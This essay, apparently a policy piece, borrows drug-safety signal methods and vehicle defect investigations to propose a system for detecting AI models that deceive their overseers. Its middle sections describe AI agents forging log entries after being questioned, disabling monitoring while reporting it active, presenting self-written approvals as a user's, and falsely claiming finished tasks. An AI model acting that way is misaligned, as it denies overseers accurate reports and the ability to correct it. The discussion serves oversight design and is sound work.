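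This was no more than chance would produce. *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's account from that month, estimates that doctors had given about 1.5 million doses by 1 June. Before the vaccine, New York hospitals had admitted 51 infants with intussusception per 100,000 infants per year. At that rate, 14 to 16 cases would occur by chance within a week of a dose, and the reporting system had 11.

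The comparison was reassuring only if doctors had reported nearly every case, and CDC knew that they had not. The Poisson distribution shows how much depends on the missing reports, taking 15 as the number of cases that chance would produce:

| Share of cases that doctors reported | Expected reports | Chance of 11 or more if the vaccine was harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All | 15 | 88% |
| Half | 7.5 | 14% |
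| A third | 5 | 1.4% |
| A quarter | 3.75 | 0.2% |

Nobody knew which row was right, so the count could not settle the question. If a regulator had ignored under-reporting and waited for a result with less than a 1 in 20 chance of arising by luck, it would have needed 23 reports that week instead of 11.

CDC had other reasons to worry. In trials before the vaccine's approval, five of 10,054 infants who received a rotavirus vaccine developed the condition, compared with one of 4,633 who did not. Chance could explain the difference, but it led CDC to examine the reports so early. The timing was also suspicious. Twelve of the 15 infants fell ill between the third and seventh day after a dose. Parents and doctors are more likely to suspect a vaccine when a child falls ill soon afterwards, which would explain some clustering. But that bias should also have produced reports of illness in the first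 two days, and there were none.

Two small studies also suggested a higher risk after vaccination. Among patients of Kaiser Permanente in Northern California, infants in the week after a dose were 5.7 times as likely to develop the condition as infants who had never had the vaccine. The confidence interval was wide, from 0.7 to 50, because only one infant had fallen ill in that week. In Minnesota, the rate in the week after a dose was 292 per 100,000 infants per year, close to the 314 at Kaiser and nearly six times the New York figure.

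CDC concluded that the data "suggest but do not establish a causal association", and in July it recommended postponing vaccination until November. It expected more data within months, and in most of the country the rotavirus season was still four to six months away. Infants would therefore lose little protection during a pause, whereas continuing to vaccinate might cause more obstructions. The manufacturer stopped distributing the vaccine at the same time.

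The stronger evidence came from an investigation that had begun on 27 May, when there were only nine reports. *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine* (Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues, 2001) compared the vaccination records of 429 infants who had developed intussusception with those of 1,763 similar infants who had not. The odds of developing it were about 22 times as high 3 to 14 days after a first dose. The investigators found the sick infants through hospital records, so the result did not depend on anyone suspecting the vaccine.

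CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* puts the risk of intussusception at 20 to 30 times the normal level in the two weeks after the first dose and three to seven times after the second, with no increase after the third. That came to one or two extra cases for every 10,000 infants. Peter and Myers, summarising a September 2001 scientific workshop, gave a similar estimate of about one in 10,000.

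By these estimates, most of the obstructions had not been reported. If every infant had received all three doses, 1.5 million doses would have covered 500,000 infants, and the true number was higher because many had not finished the course. The vaccine had therefore probably caused at least 50 to 100 obstructions, on top of those that would have happened anyway, but the regulator had received only 15 reports in total.

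On 22 October 1999, CDC's vaccine advisers withdrew their recommendation of the rotavirus vaccine. CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation* adds that the decision might not suit countries where rotavirus was more dangerous. The virus killed 20 to 40 children a year in the United States, but about 600,000 worldwide. The finding that the vaccine could cause the condition applied in every country, but whether to keep using it depended on how many children would die of rotavirus without it.

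### The Johnson & Johnson vaccine: six reports among 6.8 million doses

On 13 April 2021, the CDC and FDA recommended a pause in the use of Johnson & Johnson's single-dose Covid-19 vaccine and announced that they were reviewing six cases of clots in the veins that drain the brain after vaccination (CDC and FDA, 2021). All six patients were women aged 18 to 48, and more than 6.8 million people had received the vaccine. *CDC and FDA Call for Pause on Janssen COVID-19 Vaccine* (Fornell, 2021) reported that one of the women had died and another was in a critical condition.

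These cases were so unusual because the patients also had low levels of platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot. By the usual estimate, roughly one adult in 100,000 has this kind of brain clot each year. At that rate, chance would produce about 2.6 cases in the two weeks after 6.8 million doses, and the probability of six or more would be about 5%, which would hardly justify stopping a vaccination campaign. Now suppose, for illustration, that one in 20 of those patients also has low platelets. The expected count falls to 0.13, and the probability of six or more such cases is less than one in 100 million.

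Narrowing the definition in this way can mislead, because any six patients have something in common, and an analyst who picks that feature afterwards can make almost any cluster look too unlikely to be chance. But here the feature was already known. Advisory Board's *CDC and FDA recommend pause in use of J&J's Covid-19 vaccine* (2021) cites reporting by STAT News that the cases resembled both earlier ones after AstraZeneca's vaccine and an event that had temporarily halted Johnson & Johnson's own trial. The two vaccines used a similar modified virus to carry genetic instructions into cells. The US reviewers therefore had reason to look for this combination before they had six cases of it.

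The pause was also meant to alert doctors right away that these clots needed different treatment. Doctors usually treat clots with the blood thinner heparin, which CDC and FDA warned could be dangerous for these patients. A doctor who read the announcement would know to check for low platelets and choose another drug.

CDC's advisers met the next day without reaching a decision, according to the health magazine POZ, and met again on 23 April. By then, reviewers had confirmed 15 cases among about eight million doses. All were in women, and the rate was about seven per million doses for women under 50. Publicity prompted some of the new reports, but in this case stimulated reporting helped because it led doctors to recognise real cases. The agencies judged that the vaccine's benefits outweighed the risk and lifted the ten-day pause on 23 April, adding a warning about the clots.

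Evidence continued to accumulate after the vaccine returned to use. In May 2022, the FDA restricted it mainly to adults who could not or would not take another Covid-19 vaccine. By then the agency had confirmed 60 cases, a little over three per million doses, and nine of them were fatal. Because other vaccines were widely available, even this small risk had become hard to justify.

Both pauses were reasonable when officials ordered them, although only one of the vaccines returned to use. The few reports justified a temporary measure because the possible harm was severe and officials expected to know more soon. They were too few to estimate the risk or justify a permanent decision. Under a procedure for AI, developers or regulators should likewise record an early pause as a decision made under uncertainty and judge it by the evidence available at the time. If they treated every pause that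 ended in resumption as an embarrassment, they would wait too long before the next one.

### When a single case is definitive

Both vaccine decisions compared several cases with a background rate. Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, argue that some reactions need no such comparison, because one well-documented patient is enough to show that the drug was responsible or contributed. They describe four kinds:

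- The drug has formed the lesion. Some patients taking the diuretic triamterene, for example, develop kidney stones that consist mostly of triamterene.
- The place or pattern of the injury points to the drug, such as a mouth ulcer where a patient has held an aspirin tablet.
- A physical test can demonstrate the damage. To diagnose a light-sensitive allergy, a doctor can put the drug on two patches of skin and shine ultraviolet light on only one, alongside patches without the drug.
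- The patient has an infection, and the organism matches one in a live vaccine or a contaminated batch.

Finding triamterene in a kidney stone is not enough to show that the drug caused the stone. If the stone contains only a little triamterene, the drug may have settled on a stone the patient already had.

None of the four kinds depends on giving the drug again. Aronson and Hauben treat a reaction that returns when the patient takes the drug again as separate evidence that can strengthen a case, especially if the patient does not know when they are receiving it. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* ranks this among the strongest types of evidence that a drug caused a reaction, if doctors have confirmed the diagnosis. A reaction that merely stops when the patient stops taking the drug is weaker evidence, because many illnesses come and go.

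Doctors rarely repeat a dangerous exposure on purpose, so most evidence about re-exposure comes from accidents. Among 226 reports of liver problems after the painkiller flupirtine, *Correlation versus Causation* found 14 patients who had taken the drug again, most of them without medical supervision, and whose outcome was known. The liver problem returned or got worse in 13 of the 14. That proportion is striking, but patients whose liver problems return are more likely to appear in a database than those who take the drug again and feel fine.

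A definitive case establishes that a drug can cause a reaction, but not how often it does. Aronson and Hauben accept that researchers would still need other data to measure the risk. Similarly, one perfectly documented episode could prove that an AI model had deceived its developer, but not that it does so "consistently", as the IDAIS red line requires.

### Which AI deceptions have few innocent explanations

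An AI equivalent of the European list would contain conduct that almost never happens unless a system is misleading someone. Choosing that conduct requires estimating how often the same record would appear because of ordinary error, a user's instructions or a fault in the surrounding software.

Altering a log after a challenge is a good candidate for a behavior where a few reports are enough. Suppose an engineer asks an agent whether it ran the safety tests. The agent opens the activity log, adds an entry for a test that never took place, and then cites the entry as proof. To do this by accident, it would have to edit a file it had no reason to touch and happen to write exactly what answered the question. There are still a few innocent explanations. Someone may have told the agent to do it, as part of an experiment or a joke, or the agent may have been trying to repair a log that was in fact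 incomplete. An investigator with the full record could check each explanation fairly quickly.

An agent that falsely claims to have finished a task may have lost track of a long job, misread an error message or received a wrong result from another program. Such false claims are also common. OpenAI reported that about 2% of GPT-5's responses were deceptive, under a definition that includes many of these claims.

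Some invented figures show why the two need different treatment. Suppose people give a model 10 million tasks in a month. If innocent edits of the kind described happen once in 100 million tasks, the expected count is 0.1, even if the developer finds every one. The chance of three or more would then be about 1 in 6,500. If innocent false claims of completion happen once in 1,000 tasks, there will be about 10,000 of them. Even if users report only one in 2,000, the expected number of reports is 5, so innocent errors alone could easily produce three.

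Listed events need careful definitions. If the list covered every unexpected change to a log, the innocent rate might be one in 100,000 tasks, because agents routinely tidy, rename and compress files. For the same number of tasks, the expected count would then be 100 a month, and a single case would no longer deserve special attention. Most of the evidence comes from the facts that the edit followed a question, that it concerned the disputed action, and that the new entry was false.

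In one incident from the scheming study, Claude forged authorisation for a website's release. This looks like deception but may have a more ordinary explanation. A person who wrote such a message and attributed it to someone else would almost certainly be lying. But a language model works by continuing text, and a known fault is that it continues past the end of its own reply and writes the user's next message. It may then treat that message as genuine. The raw record can sometimes settle the matter, since it should show whether the approval appeared in the model's own output or in a file that the model deliberately created and presented as the user's.

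The following classification is a starting point:

| What the record shows | Innocent explanations to rule out | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The agent changes a disputed log entry after a question about it, and the new entry is false | An instruction, an experiment, an attempted repair | Examine the first case |
| The agent switches off its monitoring and reports that it is on | A delayed status message, a software fault | Examine the first case |
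| The agent presents an approval it wrote as a person's | Text that ran on into the user's turn | Examine the first case, starting with the raw record |
| The agent claims a task is done when it is not | Lost context, a misread error, a wrong result from a tool | Count cases and look for a pattern |
| The agent gives a false reason for an earlier action | Guessing, agreement with an insistent user | Count cases and look for a pattern |

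Before relying on these judgements, a developer could test them by searching several months of old logs for each kind of record and checking how many had innocent explanations. If a backup program had caused half of the apparent log alterations, the definition would need changing.

Here too, the severity of the harm should be judged separately from the evidence of deception. A false report that a chemical plant's alarms are working may well be an ordinary error, but it could kill people. The plant's operators should act on it at once, without waiting to learn whether the agent deceived anyone. A fabricated log entry about the layout of a spreadsheet harms nobody, but it belongs on the list because it is better evidence of whether the system will mislead an overseer.

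A single listed case, like the early vaccine reports, would justify a limited and reversible response. The developer could preserve the records, remove the agent's write access to its own log, and look for similar episodes. Removing that access has little downside, so even moderate evidence justifies it. The developer can also try something like repeat exposure by replaying the model from the same starting point, without the risk of giving a patient a dangerous drug twice.

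Dai and colleagues would need to add a route of this kind to their reporting scheme, because in their examples people act only after finding a pattern across many reports. After one report of a fabricated log, it could be a long time before anyone reported another.

### The risk of narrow drafting

The main objection to a list of grave events is that it is likely to be drafted narrowly, because companies have a strong interest in what goes on it and every extra condition removes cases. Legislators narrowed the incident categories in California's SB 53, for example, after opponents objected. A developer could also address only the listed conduct. If the list includes changes to logs, the developer might make the logs read-only, and an agent that would have altered an entry might instead leave the disputed action out of its summary. Read-only logs would still be an improvement, but a clean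 record would be weak evidence that the model had become more honest.

The best reply is that the list should only add to the ordinary procedure. The European Medicines Agency calls its own list a safety net, not a comprehensive list of terms for detecting signals, and leaves it open to review as it gains experience. Reactions missing from the list still go into the database, where analysts can find them by other means. If unlisted deceptions could still be reported and counted, a company would gain much less from keeping something off the list. It would gain even less if a listed event led only to a prompt examination. SB 53 lacks this protection, because a company need not report a deception outside its clause to the state.

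That reply works only if somebody examines the unlisted cases. A regulator with few staff may deal with the listed events and never reach the rest, so that the list, meant as a safety net, becomes the whole procedure. It is also unclear how much the European list achieves. Signals about designated events have differed only slightly from other signals in how quickly they emerged and in the reports behind them, so listing an event does not guarantee a faster response.

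Intussusception would be a poor choice for a general list of events usually caused by medicines, because about one infant in every 2,000 to 3,000 develops it without any vaccine. CDC still looked early at reports of it after RotaShield vaccination, because five infants in the trials had developed it and the manufacturer had named it on the package insert. In addition to a general list, AI developers could likewise keep a short watch list for each model, based on problems found in testing before release. If a model had twice misreported the state of its monitoring during testing, the developer would examine the first customer report of that behavior, even if no general list included it.

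## Validating a drug-safety signal and reaching a conclusion

A statistical excess or a single alarming case shows a regulator what to investigate, but the regulator usually needs evidence from outside the reports to decide whether the drug is responsible. The European procedure for gathering that evidence has six steps, and most suspicions get no further than the second.

### The European procedure, step by step

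The European Medicines Agency sets out the procedure in Module IX of its good-practice guidance:

| Step | Who acts | Deadline | What they consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The agency, for medicines with an EU-wide licence; national regulators, for the rest | Checks at least every six months, more often for newer drugs | Report counts and statistics, journal articles, warnings from other regulators |
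| Validation | Usually whoever detected the signal | None stated | The individual cases, and whether the reaction is already known |
| Confirmation | The PRAC member responsible for the drug, or the country that leads on it | 30 days | Whether the signal needs the whole committee's attention |
| Prioritisation | PRAC | A committee meeting | Severity, number of patients, alternative treatments |
| Assessment | A PRAC member whom the committee appoints, with data from the company | Normally two months for the data and two for the assessment | Trials, laboratory findings, health-record studies |
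| Recommendation | PRAC, then the EU's main medicines committee if an EU-wide licence has to change | About two weeks for the second committee | Whether the risk is new or has changed, and what to do about it |

At validation, a reviewer reads the reports instead of counting them, looking for supportive cases, in which the illness began at a plausible time and nothing else is likely to have caused it. A case is stronger if the patient improved after stopping the drug, or fell ill again after restarting it. Suppose a drug has 40 reports of liver injury, but 25 of the patients drank heavily and another 10 reports lack dates. The decision then depends mostly on the remaining five. The reviewer also checks whether the cases resemble one another, whether they are more common at higher doses, and whether a biological mechanism could explain them.

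Confirmation adds a second review of the signal. A PRAC member can decline to confirm it because another procedure already covers it, because other products with the same ingredient already carry the warning, or because the evidence is insufficient. The member must give the reason in writing, and the agency shares it with the companies. If a signal involves several countries or PRAC members, one confirmation is enough to send it to the committee. This second review is a weaker safeguard for drugs with only national licences, because the same country may both validate and confirm the signal.

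The deadlines for confirmation and assessment add up to about five months, and PRAC can ask for several rounds of data. Regulators can act sooner to protect patients, because Module IX allows temporary measures at any stage. A company must notify the authorities within three working days of deciding that a problem is an emerging safety issue.

The EU also ran a pilot in which companies searched the shared database, EudraVigilance, for signals about their own drugs. According to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), companies sent 61 separate signal notifications between February 2018 and December 2025. Regulators considered 13 valid and confirmed one. A 2025 regulation ended the pilot, but in August 2026 EMA's *Good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* page still listed the matching guidance changes as planned. The yield may have been low because regulators had already searched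 the same data.

### How many signals survived in 2025

EudraVigilance received nearly 1.8 million reports in 2025, counting follow-ups to earlier ones. From its screening of the database, journals and other regulators' warnings, EMA picked out 1,201 potential signals for detailed review:

| What happened to the potential signal | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| EMA closed it without validating it | 894 | 74.4% |
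| EMA kept it under observation | 99 | 8.2% |
| EMA was still reviewing it | 175 | 14.6% |
| It went to PRAC | 33 | 2.7% |

National regulators supplied another 27 signals, so PRAC dealt with 60 in all. By the end of the year, 26 had led to changes in product information, the official text for doctors and patients. PRAC considered routine monitoring sufficient for 12. One went to a wider review of the product, and 21 were still open. Dividing the 60 by EMA's 1,201 would be wrong, because the 1,201 leaves out the potential signals that national regulators reviewed.

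About 3% of EMA's potential signals reached PRAC, but 26 of the 38 signals on which PRAC reached a conclusion (68%) led to changes in the product information. The early reviewers therefore do most of the filtering, and the signals that reach PRAC have a good chance of being real. The figures don't show how many of the 894 closed signals were real reactions with too little evidence at the time. Finding out would require following a sample of closed signals for several years.

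### The FDA's version

The FDA does much the same work within a single agency, without needing another regulator to confirm the signal. Its safety evaluators screen the database long known as the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), then assess a signal with the staff who review that type of drug.

Under a 2007 law, the FDA also publishes a quarterly list of potential signals from the database. The list names each drug and the suspected problem, and the FDA later adds what it decided. The agency warns that listing a drug does not mean it has found a causal link. In August 2025 it began publishing the reports themselves daily instead of quarterly. Outside researchers can therefore look for patterns sooner, but they still have only the reports.

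A public list of potential AI deception signals would let customers check their own logs while the evidence was fresh. It would also prompt more reports about the listed models, and many readers would assume that a listed model had been found deceptive. A regulator could reduce both problems by recording how many reports it had received when it published each entry, and by updating the entry when it reached a decision.

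### Semaglutide and suicidal thoughts

Semaglutide, the active ingredient in Ozempic and Wegovy, belongs to a class of diabetes and weight-loss drugs that imitate the gut hormone GLP-1. European regulators have assessed two serious safety concerns about semaglutide and reached opposite conclusions about them.

The first began in Iceland, where the medicines agency received reports of suicidal thoughts and self-injury in people taking semaglutide or a related drug, liraglutide. PRAC started a review on 3 July 2023 and extended it to other drugs in the class, according to PharmTech's *EMA Reviews GLP-1 Receptor Agonists for Self-Harm Risk* (2023). Eight days after the review started, EMA (2023) said that authorities had found about 150 reports of possible cases, and that patients had used the two drugs for more than 20 million patient-years.

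The regulators could conclude little from 150 reported cases in 20 million patient-years. Even if only one adult in a hundred has suicidal thoughts in a given year, which is lower than most surveys suggest, about 200,000 people would have had them in that many patient-years with harmless drugs. The number of reports might have been much the same if the drugs had doubled or halved the risk, because nearly all cases would have gone unreported either way. Waiting for more reports would not have helped, since news of the review was likely to prompt people to file them.

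PRAC therefore turned to other evidence. Late in 2023 it asked the companies for more data and planned to return to the question in April 2024, as BioSpace's *EMA Requests More Data from GLP-1 Drugmakers in Suicidal Ideation, Self-Harm Probe* reported. It considered laboratory studies, clinical trials and two studies of health records, both identified by MedicalBrief. In the first, Wang, Volkow and colleagues (2024) used US records to compare patients on semaglutide with similar patients on other weight-loss or diabetes drugs. The second was EMA's own study of self-injury and suicide-related events in people with type 2 diabetes.

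Wang, Volkow and colleagues found that overweight patients on semaglutide were only about a quarter as likely to have a first record of suicidal thoughts as those on other weight-loss drugs. A protective effect that large is hard to believe. Some of the comparison drugs also treat depression or addiction, so the patients who received them may have been at higher risk from the start. The study is better evidence against a large increase in risk than for a benefit. The trials avoid this difference in starting risk by assigning patients at random, but many of the weight-loss trials excluded people with recent serious mental illness. No single source was conclusive, but the studies had different weaknesses and none pointed to harm.

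In April 2024, nine months after the review began, PRAC concluded that the available evidence did not support a causal link, according to EMA's *Meeting highlights from the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) 8-11 April 2024* (2024). The Pharmaceutical Journal's *EMA finds no link between GLP-1 receptor agonists and suicidal thoughts* reported that PRAC left the product information unchanged. The companies had to keep monitoring for new evidence. The UK regulator, the MHRA, also found that the evidence did not establish a causal link.

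The same conclusion had a different consequence in the United States, where the labels of GLP-1 drugs for weight loss already carried a warning about suicidal thoughts because of concerns about older weight-loss drugs. In January 2024 the FDA said it had found no evidence that the drugs caused such thoughts but could not rule out a small risk. Two years later, after pooling the results of placebo-controlled trials, it asked the makers to remove the warning. A procedure for AI would also need a way to remove a warning about a model, because otherwise people could keep suspecting the model long after better evidence had removed the reason for suspicion.

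### Semaglutide and sudden loss of sight

The second suspicion concerned non-arteritic anterior ischaemic optic neuropathy (NAION), in which poor blood flow damages the optic nerve and can cause permanent loss of vision. The suspicion became widely known in July 2024 through a study at a Boston eye hospital. Among the hospital's patients with diabetes, those on semaglutide were about four times as likely to develop NAION as those on other diabetes drugs. The study covered few cases, and patients referred to a specialist eye clinic are not typical of people with diabetes.

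PRAC began its review in January 2025, according to a Politico story that the medical blogger Wade excerpts, and finished in June. EMA's *PRAC concludes eye condition NAION is a very rare side effect* (2025) says the review arose from a periodic safety report, which companies file on each drug at set intervals. The review therefore did not follow the standard signal procedure, but PRAC weighed the same kinds of evidence.

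Several large studies of people with type 2 diabetes found that semaglutide approximately doubled the risk, adding about one case for every 10,000 person-years of treatment. Clinical trials also pointed to a slightly higher risk, but they could add only modest support because the condition is so rare. Doubling the risk adds as many cases as would occur without the drug, so the normal rate must also be about one per 10,000 person-years. A one-year trial with 10,000 people in each group would therefore produce, on average, about two cases on semaglutide and one on placebo, and chance could easily create or reverse that difference. Only studies of very large numbers of health records could measure the effect with any precision.

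PRAC accepted NAION as a "very rare" side effect of semaglutide, meaning it affects up to one user in 10,000. The drug stayed on the market, but PRAC recommended adding NAION to the product information and telling patients to contact a doctor at once if their sight suddenly worsened. Patients with confirmed NAION should stop taking semaglutide.

EMA's announcement doesn't give the number of reports, but the number would have added little. PRAC found no causal link to suicidal thoughts despite about 150 reports, and it accepted a link to NAION because larger studies had confirmed and measured the excess risk. Reports or small studies raised each question, which was then answered with data on people whose outcomes were recorded whether or not anyone suspected the drug.

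Because semaglutide doubles the risk of NAION in people with diabetes, about half of those who develop it while taking the drug would have developed it anyway. Regulators can therefore be confident that the drug causes some cases without knowing whether it caused a particular patient's. Similarly, if a new version of an AI model produced false log entries twice as often as the old one, and its developer had ruled out differences in use, the developer could be confident that something about the new version caused the increase. That alone would not show that any particular false entry was a deception, or even that the extra ones were.

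### How much evidence justifies action

In the EU, a reaction belongs in the product information once a causal link is at least a reasonable possibility. Similarly, in the US, a company must add a warning about a serious risk as soon as there is reasonable evidence of a causal association, even if nobody has proved it. Neither standard sets a percentage or requires a regulator to show that the drug is more likely than not to be the cause.

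The standard for adding a warning is fairly low because a mistaken warning usually does limited harm. It can still do some, since patients may stop taking a drug that was helping them, and doctors pay less attention to labels that list every conceivable problem. Before taking a drug off the market, regulators must also weigh its benefits against its risks. NAION met the standard for a warning but did not come close to outweighing the benefits of semaglutide for most patients.

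The outcomes in 2025 ranged from mild to serious, as EMA's list of signals for the year shows:

- PRAC chose routine monitoring for a suspected link between high doses of folic acid and cancer.
- It recommended new product information for afatinib, a cancer drug that can make eyelashes grow.
- For clozapine, an antipsychotic that can cause a dangerous loss of white blood cells, it also had a letter sent directly to health professionals.
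- A signal about older people who needed hospital treatment after a live chikungunya vaccine led to a referral, a formal review that can end in restriction, suspension or withdrawal.

During the chikungunya review, regulators suspended vaccination of people aged 65 and over, then lifted that restriction in July 2025. PRAC can also require a company to run a new study, which is useful when a link is plausible but the existing data are not enough to confirm it or rule it out.

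### Validating a signal of AI deception

Much of the European validation step would apply to reports of AI systems deceiving their overseers. A reviewer would first check whether the developer had already described the behaviour in its published safety documents, then read the cases to see whether several users had independently encountered it. If the behaviour stopped when the developer restored an earlier version, that would be like a patient recovering after stopping a drug.

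A second reviewer would be even more valuable for AI signals than for medicines, because the first will often work for the developer. The developer should not be able to close a signal alone. Writing down the reason for closing it, in a record that an outsider could inspect, would take little effort and would let reviewers check old decisions when new cases arrived.

The European timetable would be too slow for AI systems. OpenAI released and withdrew the GPT-4o update within days, so a five-month assessment would have ended long after users had moved to another version. An AI procedure would need to finish validation in days, and the developer would have to preserve the suspect version for assessors to examine. A slower assessment would still be useful after a withdrawal, because the same training method might produce the behaviour again.

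Outside evidence is the hardest part to copy for AI. Researchers could study semaglutide and NAION because hospitals and insurers had recorded patients' illnesses for their own purposes, and the drug's maker did not control those records. The closest equivalent for AI is the logs of ordinary use, which the developer usually controls. Large customers hold some logs, but each sees only part of a model's use. Unless the law gives independent researchers access to a developer's logs, or to a random sample of them, a regulator could receive thousands of reports of deception and still have to rely on the developer to learn how often it happened.

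## Opening and escalating a vehicle defect investigation

A carmaker holds much of the evidence about whether its cars are defective, just as an AI developer holds most of the logs. NHTSA can demand that evidence by opening a formal investigation, but its staff first have to find a pattern that justifies one.

### Screening complaints

The Office of Defects Investigation receives more than 6,000 complaints in an average month. Each of its investigative divisions covers particular manufacturers and reads the new complaints about their vehicles every day. Staff set aside complaints about quality, such as poor seat upholstery, and about safety problems caused by something other than the vehicle, such as a bad road surface. Statisticians also search the manufacturers' quarterly data for outliers.

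If several complaints look alike, an investigator gathers more detail. According to *Defects*, a set of NHTSA slides from the early 2000s, staff phone the owners to ask what happened before, during and after the incident, inspect some of the cars, and compare the complaint rate with that of similar models. They also search for complaints about "corporate cousins", such as the Ford Expedition and the Lincoln Navigator, which share a design but have different names. Someone investigating AI deception would also need to search for complaints about related products, because companies often sell one model inside several products.

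### Weighing severity against frequency

To judge whether a pattern deserves an investigation, the investigator places it in a risk matrix. NHTSA publishes a generic version, which combines how badly the fault could hurt someone, whether a driver would notice it, and how often it occurs:

| Would a driver notice the fault? | Possible injury | Frequency 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
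| Hardly or not at all | Severe or fatal | Yellow | Red | Red | Red | Red |
| Hardly or not at all | Moderate | Green | Yellow | Red | Red | Red |
| Probably | Severe or fatal | Green | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| Probably | Moderate | Green | Green | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Not considered | Minor | Green | Green | Green | Green | Yellow |

A fault that could kill without warning is rated red at the second level of frequency, while one that a driver would probably notice has to reach the fourth. Frequency is a rate, so ten failures among 20,000 cars count for more than a hundred among two million. Investigators count only incidents that appear to share the same fault and consequence. NHTSA has separate matrices for particular hazards, such as loss of steering, with their own definitions of each level.

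Deception of overseers would nearly always belong in the rows for faults that are hard to notice, because an overseer who could easily spot a false statement would not be misled by it. An AI regulator that copied the matrix would therefore investigate deception even when it occurred at fairly low rates. A reliable, independent monitor that caught false statements would lower the severity, as a warning light does for a vehicle fault.

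No fixed number of complaints is required to open an investigation, and a handful can be enough. On 13 November 2026, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of the magnetic chest clips on some Chicco child seats after five reports that clips had broken into small pieces. In at least one case, a child had put a piece in their mouth while the vehicle was in use. The same day, the agency opened an engineering analysis of Honda and Acura engines that failed to restart after shutting off automatically at a stop. It had 701 complaints about these failures and was already investigating similar ones in earlier Hondas.

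Before an investigation opens, staff present the issue at a weekly "Hot Issues" meeting, and the office's director decides whether to open one. A red score means the issue needs investigative action, but the director doesn't have to open an investigation. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General criticised this gap in its audit *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023).

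### From the first questions to a recall order

If a manufacturer resisted at every point, an investigation would go through these stages:

| Stage | What happens | Time goal or decision-maker |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary evaluation | NHTSA publishes the question it is investigating, requests information from the manufacturer and analyses the reply | 120 days |
| Engineering analysis | Staff test parts and vehicles, survey owners and request data from other manufacturers | 365 days |
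| Expert panel | NHTSA specialists from several fields review the evidence | The panel |
| Recall request | A letter asks the manufacturer to recall the vehicles | Director of the defects office |
| Initial decision | NHTSA states provisionally that a defect exists | An associate administrator |
| Public meeting | The manufacturer and others can respond to the evidence | No decision at this stage |
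| Final decision and recall order | NHTSA finds a defect and orders a recall | The agency's head |

The information request is the most important part of the preliminary evaluation. In it, NHTSA asks the manufacturer for documents about the suspected part or system, and for the claims, complaints and incidents it knows of. According to the older slides, the manufacturer has six weeks to answer, more than a third of the 120 days. During an engineering analysis, NHTSA can also request data from competitors, which it needs to judge whether the suspect vehicle is unusual.

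Most investigations end well before the later stages, with a voluntary recall or a closed case, but closing a case does not clear the vehicle. In 2026, NHTSA ended a preliminary evaluation of Smart Summon, a feature that lets a Tesla drive itself to its owner across a car park, after Tesla sent out six software updates. *Tesla Smart Summon investigation closed by NHTSA* (2026) reports the agency's statement that closing the case "does not constitute a finding that a safety-related defect does not exist". A regulator closing an investigation of an AI model should include a similar statement, because the developer would otherwise be tempted to advertise the closure as proof that the model is honest.

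### Petitions from the public

Anyone can petition NHTSA to investigate a suspected defect. The agency must grant or deny the petition within 120 days, and if it denies the petition, it has another 45 days to publish its reasons. Someone who files an ordinary complaint has no right to such an answer. Petitions under review in November 2026 concerned Hyundai Palisade windscreens that would not demist, engine failures in Ford trucks, and breathalysers that lock a car's ignition.

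News reports can make a petition sound more serious than it is. In October 2026, AutoSpies' *NHTSA Opens Probe For Tesla Robotaxis Speeding And Ignoring School Zones* described a petition supported by one complaint and three social media reports, when NHTSA was still deciding whether to investigate.

The agency often misses its deadline. The auditors found that it took 331 days to grant one petition and 695 to deny another. Staff said that some denials took longer because managers wanted to word them tactfully. Even so, the right would be worth copying for AI. A customer or researcher whose suspicions a developer had dismissed could then require the regulator to explain in writing why it was not investigating.

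### Tesla's Autopilot

Autopilot keeps a Tesla in its lane and controls its speed, but the driver has to supervise it. In August 2021, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation after identifying 11 crashes since 2018 in which Teslas had hit vehicles at emergency scenes. The crashes killed one person and injured 17. Most happened after dark, at scenes marked by flashing lights, flares or cones. The agency had noticed this unusual kind of crash even though its opening document, *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021), lists no complaints from owners. The investigation covers an estimated 765,000 cars.

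The obvious explanation for the crashes was that the drivers had not been watching the road. NHTSA needed to find out whether Autopilot's design had contributed to their inattention. It requested data from Tesla and 12 other manufacturers, added six crashes to the original list and removed one that did not fit.

In June 2022 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. According to its *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), the emergency scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact in the crashes with video. Eleven of the 16 crashes had detailed data from the car. In those 11, all the drivers had their hands on the wheel, but none took evasive action between five and two seconds before the crash. Nine of the 11 cars gave no attention warning until the final minute before impact. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before the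 crash.

Most of the drivers had passed Autopilot's attention test without paying attention. The test mainly checked for hands on the wheel, and a driver can hold the wheel while looking elsewhere. It was therefore harder to blame the drivers alone than if they had ignored repeated warnings. NHTSA stated that a driver's misuse does not rule out a defect, particularly if the system's design makes the misuse foreseeable.

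By the time it closed the analysis in April 2024, the agency had reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had alleged that Autopilot was in use. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the breakdown:

| Result of the review | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The Tesla hit something in its path | 211 |
| The Tesla lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 |
| The driver accidentally turned off automatic steering but not speed control | 111 |
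| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 |
| There was too little information | 131 |
| The crash was unrelated, or Autopilot was not fully on | 81 |
| The car was using Full Self-Driving, a more advanced system | 75 |
| Other | 37 |

Only the first three groups, 467 crashes in total, counted towards the finding. Investigators therefore excluded more than half of the original reports after examining them. For 109 of the crashes in the first group, they could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. In 59 of those, the driver would have had it in view for at least five seconds.

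NHTSA did not rely on a simple comparison of manufacturers' crash rates. Tesla's cars can report crashes over the mobile network, but they mostly do so when an airbag or similar device goes off, and airbags inflate in only 18% of police-reported crashes. Most other manufacturers relied mainly on customers to report crashes. Tesla might therefore know about a larger share of its crashes than its competitors did of theirs, while still missing many.

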